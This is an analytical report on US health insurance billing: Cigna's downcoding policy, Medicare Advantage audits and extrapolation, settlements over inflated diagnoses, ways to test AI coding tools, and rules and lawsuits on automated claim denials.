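On 1 October 2025, the insurer Cigna introduced a policy of paying for certain level 4 and 5 visits and consultations at one level lower. Cigna uses 12 months of claims to identify physicians who consistently bill higher levels than their peers for diagnoses that are not usually complex (Pierce, 2025, *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*). It first said that more than 97% of providers would be unaffected. By March 2026 it said the policy affected around 1% of its physicians, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*.

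Cigna pays the lower amount first. The provider can then send records for reconsideration and appeal if Cigna upholds the cut, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions*.

In a letter asking Cigna to withdraw the policy, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2025) argued that the policy conflicts with the guidelines for visit levels. Under the policy, Cigna judges a visit by the "encounter criteria on the claim". A claim lists diagnoses but not the doctor's reasoning or the minutes spent. A doctor who spends 45 minutes on an established patient with high blood pressure can correctly bill level 5 by time, but the claim shows a common diagnosis and an expensive code.

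The Texas Medical Association asked Cigna to educate the few physicians who make errors instead. Sleep specialists complained that Cigna had not disclosed the algorithms that could trigger a cut.

A rule based on claims is also easy to game. If the rule treats a longer list of diagnoses as a sign of a more complex visit, a clinic's software can add every true condition the doctor mentioned. A doctor who lists only the main problem may still be paid one level lower for an equally complex visit, like the doctors with brief notes in the threshold example.

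| Programme | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Cigna, nationally | In force, affecting around 1% of its physicians (March 2026) |
| Cigna, California | Paused after the state medical association questioned its legality (September 2025) |
| Cigna, Maryland | Regulator ordered an end to automatic reductions; Cigna continues "limited reviews" (March 2026) |
| Aetna Better Health | Similar reviews in use (December 2025) |
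| Other insurers | Several paused, delayed or withdrew policies (April 2026), while several announced automatic ones in the year to September 2026 |

An editor's note in Cantrell (2025), *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*, reported the California pause. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Cigna temporarily pauses downcoding policy* reported a wider pause that began on the policy's first day. Any such pause was short or partial, because Maryland opened an investigation on 12 November 2025 after a referral from its complaints unit (Maryland Insurance Administration, *Consent Order*, 2026).

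The Maryland regulator fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop automatic downcoding, according to Becker's *Maryland fines Cigna $80K, demands halt to automatic downcoding*. The order matters more than the fine, which is small for a national insurer. Under state law, an insurer that doubts a claim must deny all or part of it, give reasons and ask for the information it needs. It may not substitute a lower code and leave the doctor to object, as the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* explains. The regulator also examined the state's four other largest insurers and did not find them downcoding.

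### What an appeal is worth

Downcoding usually costs a practice $15 to $75 per claim, and many practices do not appeal because the paperwork costs more than that, according to *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?* (Hardy, 2026). Some insurers record the cut as an ordinary contractual adjustment, so a practice may not notice it.

Suppose an appeal takes $25 of staff time and has a 70% chance of recovering $30. A single appeal then loses $4 on average. Under Cigna's policy, however, a physician who has appealed five reductions can leave the programme if the reviews show correct billing at least 80% of the time. If leaving would save $30 on each of 200 visits a year, it makes sense to spend $125 on five appeals. But a physician with a 70% chance on each appeal has only a 53% chance of winning at least four of the five. When the policy began, Cigna accepted these appeals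 only by fax.

Nobody appears to have published the success rate of downcoding appeals. AHA says insurers often reverse these cuts but gives no figure. PHTI reports that Medicare Advantage plans overturned 82% of the denials that people appealed, but those were prior authorization denials, and people appealed only 12% of them. They probably chose the strongest cases, so the 82% does not mean that most denials were wrong. AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) describes a new state law that lets doctors appeal downcoded claims in batches, which would reduce the cost per appeal and could produce better evidence.

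### Medicare's cut for every plan

Medicare's coding intensity adjustment, the 5.9% cut to every Medicare Advantage plan's risk scores, does not separate gaming from complete coding. The table compares two plans with identical members under that cut and a deeper one:

| | Cut of 5.9% | Cut of 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that codes like Original Medicare | 94.1% of the correct payment | 90.9% |
| Plan that codes 10% more | 103.5% | 100% |

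A 9.1% cut would bring the second plan's payment to the correct level. But coding 10% more would still raise a plan's payment by 10% under any cut, so a deeper cut would leave most of the incentive in place and reduce payments further for the plan that did not code more.

### Early gains and late adopters

Dai and colleagues expect something similar in ordinary insurance. They argue that providers with AI scribes earn more at first, but that as the tools spread, insurers tighten audits, downcode visits or offer lower rates at contract renewal. The gains then shrink, and providers that adopted late are paid the lower rates without having received the extra income early on.

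Suppose ten equal practices each bill an insurer $1 million. Eight adopt scribes and bill 4% more, so the insurer's total rises from $10 million to $10.32 million. At renewal, the insurer cuts all its rates by 3.1% to bring the total back down. The eight adopters end up with about $1,008,000 each and the other two with $969,000. If those two then adopt scribes and the insurer adjusts again, every practice is back at $1 million but now pays for a scribe. This happens even though each practice does better by adopting a scribe, whatever the others do, as long as the scribe costs less than the extra 4%.

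Events in 2026 support the first part of this argument. Adopters of AI scribes at UCSF billed slightly more, with no rise in denials, and some insurers responded with automatic cuts. But insurers do not seem to expect these cuts to cancel the gains soon. DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the actuaries PwC consulted at 27 health plans for its 2027 forecast named AI documentation and coding as the biggest driver of rising costs. Labour, supplies and patients' use of care still account for more of the increase.

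The evidence that late adopters lose is much weaker. DHI warns that small practices may face already lowered rates, but it offers no data on contract rates, and its examples are the Cigna and Aetna programmes that Dai and colleagues had already described. Cigna's policy targets physicians who bill above their peers, so it should mostly spare a clinic that has no scribe and hasn't changed its billing, unless the clinic treats unusually complex patients. A cut in everyone's rates, however, would hurt that clinic.

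The targeted programmes may become less useful as scribes spread. If most doctors bill higher levels, the peer average rises and adopters no longer stand out. An insurer that wants to reduce spending would then have to cut prices for everyone. PHTI's workshop participants generally favoured some kind of price change, including lower payments for practices whose billing levels suddenly rise.

Several participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars" over prior authorization, in which automated systems on both sides multiply the messages per request. Each submission costs an insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30, so three rounds would cost $180 to $240 in total.

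Dai and colleagues want regulators to make insurers publish their downcoding criteria and allow appeals. Publication would help honest doctors supply what an insurer needs, but it would also show those gaming the system the easiest way to pass. The effect depends on which evidence the criteria use. Anyone with a scribe can easily add text to a note, but a prescription or laboratory order made during the visit is harder to fake, and a doctor who did the work already has it on record. Criteria based on such records would make gaming harder without requiring longer notes from honest doctors.

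## How auditors test codes, claims and models

A payer can check whether the patient's chart contains the diagnosis on the claim, and whether the patient had the condition. If software proposed the code, auditors can also test whether the software behaves reliably across many charts. A code can pass one of these checks and fail another. Most US billing audits rely on the first check, because a trained coder can do it from the notes alone.

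### One chart, three questions

In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found 66,000 patients with a recorded diagnosis of diabetic cataract who had already had cataract surgery, according to Washington Monthly (2026). Cataract surgery replaces the clouded lens with an artificial one, so a patient who has had it in both eyes cannot still have the condition.

A hypothetical Medicare Advantage member with diabetes had both lenses replaced in 2019. Her doctor signed a note from this year's check-up that reads "type 2 diabetes with diabetic cataract, stable, continue monitoring".

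| Question | Who can answer it | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the record contain the diagnosis? | A certified coder | The signed note from this year's visit | Yes |
| Did the patient have the condition? | A doctor or nurse | The 2019 operation report, an eye examination | No |
| Does the software behave reliably? | Someone who can run it on many charts | The software, its logs and a set of test notes | One chart cannot settle it |

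US coding guidelines steer auditors toward checking whether a code matches the clinician's documentation. The guidelines tell coders to rely on the clinician's statement that the patient has a condition, whatever clinical criteria the clinician used. An auditor who wants to reject the diagnosis itself needs a separate step, clinical validation, in which someone with medical training judges the evidence. This step costs more per chart and can lead to disputes between doctors.

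The opposite failure, in which a patient was ill and received treatment but the provider cannot produce the paperwork, is also common. Sellers Dorsey's *CRUSH RFI Submission Summary* (2026) reports that officials classed $31.1 billion of Medicaid payments as improper in 2024, and that 74% of this was due solely to missing documentation. An "improper payment" rate is therefore a poor measure of how many patients lacked the condition on the claim.

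AI-written notes weaken the first test because they make the right words easy to produce. When doctors typed their own notes, the phrase "continue monitoring" was at least a sign that the doctor had thought about the condition. An ambient scribe connected to the health record could copy a mistaken entry for "diabetic cataract" from an old problem list and draft the rest of the sentence in the form coders look for. Coding software could then propose the code from that sentence. The note and the code would agree, but both would come from the same mistake. The only independent evidence would be the signature of a doctor who may sign dozens of notes a day.

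### Audits of hospital and office claims

In Original Medicare, a claim can meet four kinds of check, and most claims meet only the first.

1. **Before payment.** Automatic edits catch invalid or incompatible codes. A claims contractor can also hold a provider's claims if its billing looks unusual, ask for 20 to 40 charts, explain the errors and repeat the exercise for up to three rounds. CMS can suspend payments altogether when it has a credible allegation of fraud. JD Supra's *CMS Issues Request for Information* reports that the agency's Fraud Defense Operations Center, a unit set up in 2025, has produced $1.8 billion in savings.
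2. **Recovery audits.** Private contractors review paid claims from the previous three years on topics that CMS has approved. They keep a percentage of what they recover and lose that fee if the provider wins on appeal.
3. **Fraud investigations.** Other contractors look into suspicious billing patterns and pass the serious cases to law enforcement.
4. **Inspector-general reviews.** The health department's inspector general chooses its own subjects, publishes its findings and recommends repayment, which CMS then has to collect. It can also bar people and companies from federal programmes. It barred more than 1,200 between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Halleman (2026), in *HHS watchdog says it’s targeting Medicaid, Medicare Advantage fraud*.

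Paying recovery auditors a percentage of what they recover steers them toward expensive claims. A hospital stay with severe malnutrition as its only major complication is a good target because removing the malnutrition code saves about $16,000. Correcting an office visit billed one level too high saves perhaps $30, so these contractors have little reason to look for the small, repeated increases that scribes could produce.

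To audit Medicare Advantage plans, the inspector general picks diagnoses that other data make doubtful, such as an acute stroke that a doctor's office recorded for someone who never went to a hospital. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) describes two such audits, of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, published in September 2026. The inspector general estimated almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

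CMS audits these plans through its own programme, risk adjustment data validation (RADV). It samples a plan's members and asks the plan for medical records that support each HCC it was paid for. Coders look for at least one record from an eligible visit in the right year, with a valid signature, that contains the diagnosis. If the plan has no such record, CMS counts the payment for that category as an overpayment. The member with the artificial lenses would pass, because RADV checks only the medical record.

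### From 200 members to a whole plan

Auditors cannot read every chart, so they review a random sample and project the result onto the rest. Lawyers call this extrapolation, and most of the money at stake in an audit depends on it.

Suppose a plan has 20,000 members with at least one paid condition. CMS samples 200 of them and finds that 20 have one unsupported diagnosis each, worth $3,000 a year, and the rest have none. The average overpayment is $300 per sampled member, with a standard deviation of about $900. The plan would owe $60,000 if it repaid only the errors in the sample. Projecting the average onto all 20,000 members gives an estimated overpayment of $6 million.

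The sample might have been unlucky, so the auditor works out a confidence interval and usually demands only its lower end:

20,000 × ($300 − z × $900 ÷ √200),

where z is 1.645 for a 90% interval and 2.576 for a 99% interval. The 90% interval runs from $3.9 million to $8.1 million. The inspector general uses this interval, so it would recommend that the plan repay $3.9 million. CMS's 2012 method for RADV uses the 99% interval, whose lower end is $2.7 million.

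The sample size matters more to the government than to the plan.

| Members sampled | Lower end, 90% interval | Lower end, 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | $1.0 million | Below zero |
| 200 | $3.9 million | $2.7 million |
| 800 | $5.0 million | $4.4 million |

With a sample of 35 members, the government could not collect anything by projection under the 99% rule, even though its best estimate is still $6 million. Under the 90% rule, raising the sample from 200 to 800 members adds about $1.1 million to the demand. The 600 extra reviews would cost $120,000 even at $200 each.

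The formula assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is doubtful for small samples where most members have no error and a few have large ones. Plans can challenge an extrapolated demand on these grounds or argue that the sample was not random, but they gain most by overturning individual findings. Each of the 20 unsupported diagnoses represents 100 others in the projection, so overturning one lowers the $6 million estimate by $300,000.

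### The fight over RADV

In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible Medicare Advantage contracts every year, up from about 60. It planned to sample 35 to 200 records per plan, depending on the plan's size, and to increase its number of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000. It also wanted to finish the audits for payment years 2018 to 2024 by early 2026.

The plan relied on a 2023 rule, which a federal judge in Texas struck down four months after the plan was announced. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra* (2025), the rule had added extrapolation to the regulations, starting with payment year 2018, and eliminated the fee-for-service adjuster. Humana, the insurer that sued, wanted the adjuster restored.

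The adjuster is an allowance for errors in Original Medicare's own records. In a simplified case, 100 people in Original Medicare have a diabetes code, but only 95 have diabetes, and each of those 95 costs an extra $3,000. CMS divides the total extra cost of $285,000 by the 100 codes and sets the price of the code at $2,850. A plan with 95 true codes and 5 false ones then receives $285,000, which equals its patients' extra cost. If auditors take back the payments for the 5 false codes, the plan keeps $270,750 and is 5% short. The insurers therefore say that a plan should repay only errors beyond the rate in Original Medicare.

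The arithmetic is correct for false codes, but it omits undercoding in Original Medicare, which has the opposite effect and raises the price of each recorded condition. An allowance that corrected only for false codes would favour the plans.

The judge ruled that CMS had failed to give proper notice, without deciding who was right about the adjuster. CMS proposed dropping it in 2018 and did so in 2023 for different reasons (Mintz, 2025). America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), the insurers' trade association, argues that the public therefore never had a chance to comment on the reason that counted, CMS's conclusion that the law does not require the adjuster in audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*, the judge also found that the error did harm, because plans had relied on the older policy from 2018 to 2023.

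Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 rule* argues that the ruling returned audits to the 2012 standard and left the validity of the announced audits in doubt. Mintz adds that the inspector general had already finalized some extrapolated audits for 2018 and 2019, so plans that repaid those sums did so under a rule the court has since vacated.

CMS appealed on 21 November 2025. Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al* puts the amount at stake in the billions of dollars. In March 2026 a group of economists and health policy scholars supported CMS in a brief to the appeals court.

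On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed changes to RADV as part of a much larger anti-fraud package. It expects the changes to recover about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year on average, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). Public comments are due by 19 January 2027, and CMS has set no date for a final rule. Two days after the proposal, Humana's shares fell 13% and UnitedHealth's fell 10%, according to EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026).

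### When the auditor uses AI

CMS said in 2025 that software would search the records and flag unsupported diagnoses for its coders to confirm. Software is well suited to this because the work is mostly finding a passage in a long file. But it automates the first of the three questions, the one that AI-written notes have made easier to pass. For example, a program that searches the member's chart for "diabetic cataract" will find the phrase.

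Using software to flag unsupported diagnoses also affects the estimate of overpayments. If the software catches 80 of every 100 unsupported diagnoses and coders check only what it flags, the audit will miss the other 20 and the projection will be a fifth too low. If coders accept its flags without checking them, false alarms count as overpayments and the projection may be too high. The auditor can measure both errors by having coders review a random set of records without seeing what the software flagged.

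Plans audited with this software can also use it. A plan that runs it on its own charts before CMS does can withdraw the codes it cannot support. After an audit begins, the plan can use it to find the one record that justifies keeping a payment.

### What audits recover, deter and cost

Like fraud lawsuits, audits save Medicare more through deterrence than through repayments. In *Monitoring for Waste* (2024), the economist Maggie Shi found that each dollar Medicare spent on recovery audits of hospitals saved it $24 to $29. Most of the saving came from admissions that hospitals stopped making, and she found no sign that patients' health suffered. The audits also raised hospitals' administrative costs, mostly at the start, including spending on software to assess whether an admission was necessary.

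Those audits mostly checked whether patients needed to be in hospital. Their implications for coding are less clear, because hospitals have an easier way to respond there. If an auditor rejects D62 because the chart never mentions follow-up blood tests, the hospital can stop billing the code, or it can add a mention of the tests to its note template, which satisfies the auditor without lowering the bill.

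Recovery audits have also produced more disputes than Medicare could handle. Hospitals appealed so many rejected claims for short stays that in 2014 CMS offered to settle the backlog for 68 cents on the dollar. Auditors who work on commission have reason to reject doubtful claims, and hospitals have reason to appeal when thousands of dollars are at stake.

CMS's forecasts are far larger than past results. It expects the whole November package to save $90 billion over ten years (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*). The proposal would make it easier for the agency to refuse or revoke a provider's enrolment, and would require Medicare Advantage plans to report providers they suspect of fraud. That requirement could conflict with a plan's financial interest, since a clinic that exaggerates diagnoses may be raising the plan's revenue.

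### Settlements over added diagnoses

False Claims Act cases go further than audits because liability depends on what the company knew. The largest recent cases all concern diagnoses in Medicare Advantage.

| Company | Date (2026) | Amount | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | January | $556 million | Adding diagnoses to patients' charts after visits |
| Aetna | March | $117.7 million | Adding codes from chart reviews but leaving wrong ones in place; obesity codes that did not fit patients' body mass |
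| Complete Health | August | $14.1 million | Causing false diagnosis codes to reach Medicare |
| Monogram Health | August | $2.4 million | Inflating codes under contracts with Cigna and Humana |
| The Villages Health | August | $541.5 million | Unsupported codes and chart amendments that the treating clinician had not started or approved |

The Villages Health ran primary care clinics for a large retirement community in Florida. Becker's ASC Review's *Florida provider group pays $541.5M to settle MA diagnosis inflation allegations* reports that the group itself disclosed its bad diagnosis codes in December 2024. The codes had gone to Humana, UnitedHealthcare and Florida Blue from 2020 to 2024. Central Florida Public Media's *The Villages Health’s $541 million settlement highlights the cost of ‘upcoding’* (2026) reports that the insurers bear part of the settlement and that prosecutors allege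 the group kept an extra $361 million. The group later went bankrupt, and Humana bought it. RISE's *Chart amendments and plan repayment sit at the center* notes that the settlement includes no finding of liability.

The amendments show a weakness in record-based audits. If someone adds a diagnosis to an old note, an auditor who sees only the final text will accept the code. With the edit history, the auditor can ask who added the diagnosis, when, and whether the doctor agreed.

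According to Bloomberg Government's *Aetna Agrees to $118 Million Settlement in Medicare Fraud Suit* (2026), Aetna collected records from providers and had coders look for additional conditions, but allegedly failed to withdraw inaccurate codes. These chart reviews concerned payment year 2015. HMP Global Learning Network's *Aetna Reaches $117.7M Settlement* describes a second allegation, for 2018 to 2023, involving obesity diagnoses that did not match patients' recorded body mass index. A simple program could have found these mismatches by comparing two fields in the record.

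Software had a clearer role in the Kaiser case. Prosecutors alleged that Kaiser mined patients' histories for conditions it had not yet reported, then urged doctors to add them to notes, sometimes more than a year after the visit. HealthLeaders' *Medicare Advantage Insurers Face New Curbs* puts the improper payments at about $1 billion for 2009 to 2018. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing. If that estimate is right, Kaiser settled for little more than half of its alleged gain, before legal fees, under a law that allows triple damages.

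Earlier cases also involved chart mining or software. DaVita paid $270 million in 2018, partly over chart reviews that added codes but did not remove unsupported ones. Cigna's $172 million settlement in 2023 covered similar reviews and diagnoses from home visits. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million in Medicare Advantage False Claims settlement* (2026) discusses it alongside Aetna's. In 2024 the insurer Independent Health agreed to pay up to $98 million over the work of its chart-mining company, DxID, which searched old records and asked doctors to sign off on more diagnoses. Practice Fusion, which made health records software, paid $145 million in 2020 after taking money from an opioid maker to build prompts that encouraged prescribing. That case concerned treatment, but it showed that prosecutors would pursue a vendor over what its software suggested to doctors.

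Much of the conduct in these cases predates the use of language models in billing, and investigators usually needed an insider or the company's own disclosure to uncover it. In the Complete Health case, Sidley's *$14.1 Million FCA Settlement Underscores Medicare Advantage Coding Scrutiny* (2026) traces the suit to a whistleblower who had worked for two Medicare Advantage insurers. Two of three provider settlements in the summer of 2026 gave the company credit for disclosing the problem itself, according to WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026). Automation may leave fewer insiders, because a program that adds a false code leaves only a log, with no coder who knows about the code and can report it.

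CMS also proposed to stop counting diagnoses toward payment when plans cannot link them to a visit, which it expected to save more than $7 billion in 2027, Healthcare Dive reported. It has since finalized the removal of certain sources of diagnoses, according to Mondaq's *Ready for 2027*. This may do more than any audit to stop plans from mining charts, because they have no reason to look for codes that Medicare will not pay for.

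### Testing the software

Claims auditors find errors one chart at a time. If a program caused the errors, testing it can show the cause. Four kinds of tests are suited to coding tools.

A reviewer compares the recording of a visit with the signed note, listening for each statement that supports the bill. If the note for a level 4 visit says the doctor adjusted a blood pressure drug, the recording or the prescription record should show the change. An examination finding missing from the recording is weaker evidence against the note, since doctors often don't say findings aloud. The recording's length is also a rough check on visits billed by time, though time spent on the chart before or after the visit counts too.

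This test requires a recording. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that the scribe company Nabla erased its audio, which protects patients' privacy but makes the test impossible later. The Permanente Medical Group, an early large user of scribes, reported in 2024 that reviewers gave 35 notes an average quality score of 48 out of 50. The score is encouraging about the notes, but it did not measure whether the billing codes were right.

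Rewording a clinical note and running it through the coding software again can expose manipulation. Auditors can also test the software itself by rewording many ordinary notes and counting how often the codes change. Language models can give different answers to identical text, so auditors should first run each original note several times to measure how much the codes vary without rewording.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If rewording changes the payment on 12 of 200 notes and raises it on 10 of those 12, chance is an unlikely explanation. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 10 or more of the 12 would be increases only about 2% of the time. The same test works on an insurer's software, where the concern is that harmless rewording turns approvals into denials.

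**Tracking code rates before and after launch.** A hospital can apply the difference-in-differences method of the San Francisco scribe study to its own codes. If its use of D62 rises from 20% to 30% of bowel operations after launch, while the rate at similar hospitals without the tool rises from 20% to 23%, about 7 percentage points of the increase remain unexplained. That is 70 extra codes per 1,000 operations, worth up to $364,000. The insurers' comparison of anemia codes with transfusions was a similar test that didn't use launch dates.

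A hospital can use a jump in the rate to decide which charts to pull, but the jump does not prove that the codes are false, and courts have been wary of such statistics. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by the data firm Integra Med Analytics, which had compared a Texas hospital system's use of complication codes with that of other hospitals. The court thought it just as plausible that the system's hospitals had followed CMS's guidance sooner than others.

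A useful log of a coding tool's suggestions records each code proposed, the passage it relied on, the software version, and what the coder or doctor did and when. If the log shows that the tool proposed 900 additions and 40 removals in a month, the hospital can ask why. The version number matters because vendors update their models, and an auditor in 2029 cannot reproduce a suggestion from 2026 with a different model.

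### Who has to run these tests

Hospitals, vendors and researchers run these tests voluntarily. No general federal rule requires a provider to carry out any of the four on its coding software. Hall Render's *CMS Issues Sweeping Anti-Fraud RFI Under New CRUSH Initiative* (2026) lists AI in coding among the topics of CMS's February 2026 *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare*, which preceded the November proposal.

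Existing duties apply to claims and diagnoses, whatever tool produced them. Providers must keep records that support their claims and repay overpayments they identify. Medicare Advantage plans must run a compliance programme with internal audits, and an executive must certify that the diagnoses the plan submits are accurate to the best of the company's knowledge. A plan could meet these duties by checking a sample of charts each year without testing the software that assigned the codes.

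Companies that settle fraud cases can face stricter audit terms. Independent Health, for example, signed a five-year agreement with the inspector general that requires an outside reviewer to check a sample of members' charts and the company's controls every year. For everyone else, access depends largely on the contract with the vendor. A hospital may be unable to audit its own coding software if it did not negotiate for logs, old model versions and the right to run test notes.

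## Rules for automated claim decisions

US law has more rules for the software that payers use to decide claims than for the software that providers use to code them. Most of the rules for payers' software protect patients from wrongful denials, and few address wrongful approvals. Which rules apply depends on who pays for the patient's care.

### Who regulates which coverage

The table follows a survey of the rules that KFF published in May 2026.

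| Coverage | Main regulator | Rule on automated denials |
|---|---|---|
| Original Medicare | CMS | In the WISeR pilot, a clinician must review every denial |
| Medicare Advantage | CMS | Software must take account of the individual patient, and a health professional must review medical denials |
| Medicaid managed care | States, under federal rules | "An individual" with suitable expertise must decide to deny; the rules do not mention AI |
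| Policies that insurers sell to people and employers | State insurance regulators, above a federal minimum | Varies by state |
| Employer plans that pay their own claims | US Department of Labor | "Full and fair" review, with no guidance on AI |

Which laws govern a claim depends on who pays it, even when two patients' cards carry the same insurer's name. If a small clinic in Texas buys a policy for its workers, the insurer pays their claims from its own money and Texas insurance law applies. If a hospital chain pays its workers' claims itself and hires the insurer only to process them, a federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), exempts the plan from most state insurance laws. KFF expects ERISA to override state AI laws on claims review for these plans as well.

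Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans like the second nurse's. The same program may review both nurses' claims, but only the first nurse can rely on the Texas rules about it. An insurer may choose to use one process for everyone, which would also benefit the second nurse, but it isn't required to.

### What the rules require

Regulations from 2023 bar Medicare Advantage plans from deciding medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. In guidance from 2024, CMS gave the example of an algorithm that predicts how long a patient will need nursing care. A plan may use the prediction but may not end care based on it alone. Mello and colleagues point out that plans do not have to set up a process to ensure they meet these standards. CMS also proposed rules in 2024 against bias in plans' AI, but the Trump administration did not adopt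 them.

State laws differ in how far they keep software out of a denial:

- California lets only a physician or another qualified professional deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's AI tool must consider the patient's own history, and the insurer must periodically assess the tool and revise it to improve its accuracy.
- Texas bars review companies from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. The state's insurance commissioner can inspect such systems at any time. The ban does not extend to software for administrative support or fraud detection.
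- Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make medical denials and forbids relying solely on an automated process.

Utah also requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the public, the regulator, providers and members. Few insurers disclose it without such a requirement. Mello and colleagues report that less than a quarter tell providers when they have used AI.

The word "solely" in a law like Illinois's could allow a program to recommend a denial and a doctor to approve it with a click. The Texas wording is stricter, though it is unclear whether a program that only summarises the chart has made part of the decision. Mello and colleagues would go further and require insurers to attest that no AI tool summarised the file for the professional who decides a complex request.

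Most of these laws cover only decisions about medical necessity. They may not apply when an insurer pays for an office visit at a lower level than billed or refuses a claim because the policy excludes the service. Maryland stopped Cigna's automatic downcoding with a general law on how insurers must pay claims.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin explains how existing insurance law, including the laws against unfair trade practices, applies to AI. It covers every kind of state-regulated insurance and every stage of the business, including fraud detection and payment. Insurers should have written policies for their AI systems and controls to limit harm. Regulators can ask how an insurer or its vendor built, tested and audited a model.

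For employer plans, ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of each claim, but the Labor Department has not explained what this means when software does the reviewing. Its rules require a plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but not before the first denial. Few patients appeal, so the rules don't require a professional to review most of these denials. ERISA also requires employers to monitor the companies they hire to run their plans. According to KFF, workers have not yet won a lawsuit accusing an employer of neglecting this duty for a health plan.

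### Attempts to override state AI laws

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws could also remove the protections that ERISA leaves in place. In 2025 Republicans in Congress failed to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so state rules on claims review stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

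The administration's later AI framework recommends that Congress pre-empt "cumbersome" state AI laws but let states keep enforcing general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. An insurance rule on who may deny a claim could fall into either category. KFF described the matter as an open question in May 2026, when the framework was still a set of recommendations.

### The lawsuits over bulk denials

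In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a Cigna program that compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses that Cigna accepts for it. According to NFP (2025), a benefits consultancy, the lawsuit that followed cited more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, with Cigna's doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

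This kind of check can wrongly deny a claim when the patient had an unusual but valid reason for the procedure, and it can wrongly pay a provider who lists an accepted diagnosis the patient doesn't have. The lawsuit concerns only the first kind of error. The plaintiffs argue that their plans required a medical director to review denials for medical necessity.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case against Cigna proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). According to Courthouse News, he dismissed three plaintiffs' legal claims because, by Cigna's account, the algorithm had not evaluated their insurance claims. By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained on the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which asked the court for more time.

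A Minnesota lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company in 2023, alleging that it used the program to override doctors and cut off care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum replied that the tool is a guide for families and providers and does not decide coverage, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

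The dispute therefore depends on how staff used the prediction, which outsiders cannot see. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some or all of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, as Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Georgetown Law tracks a similar suit against Humana in Kentucky.

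UnitedHealth has already agreed to pay $20.25 million to settle a US Department of Labor lawsuit about cruder automation. The department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for self-funded employers, in July 2023, alleging that it had wrongly denied claims for emergency room visits and urine drug tests in at least 2,136 plans. For the drug tests, the complaint alleged that UMR "applied no standard and simply denied all the claims", according to the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*.

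UMR agreed to pay $20.25 million and stop using the disputed protocols, and a court approved the settlement in March 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025) reports. The Department of Labor relied on general ERISA duties, including the duty to follow the plan's terms, so it did not need an AI rule. The same reasoning would apply if a language model had issued the denials.

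### WISeR: AI contractors in Original Medicare

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 groups of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS hired six technology companies to review requests for these services and plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

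A provider can ask for approval before treatment. If the company approves, Medicare generally pays the later claim. If it refuses, the provider can send the request again, or treat the patient anyway and appeal once the claim is denied. A provider that does not ask has its claim held for review before payment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes these steps in a decision that congress.wiki (2026) reproduces.

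The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare does not spend. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sets out a formula that amounts to

payment = r × N × A × (1 − b),

where N is the number of requests that never led to a paid claim, A is the average past payment for the service, b is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied before the pilot, and r is the company's percentage. Suppose a company's refusals stand in 700 cases, the average payment is $1,000, b is 3% and r is 10%. The company earns $67,900. One more lasting refusal is worth $97, and an approval is worth nothing.

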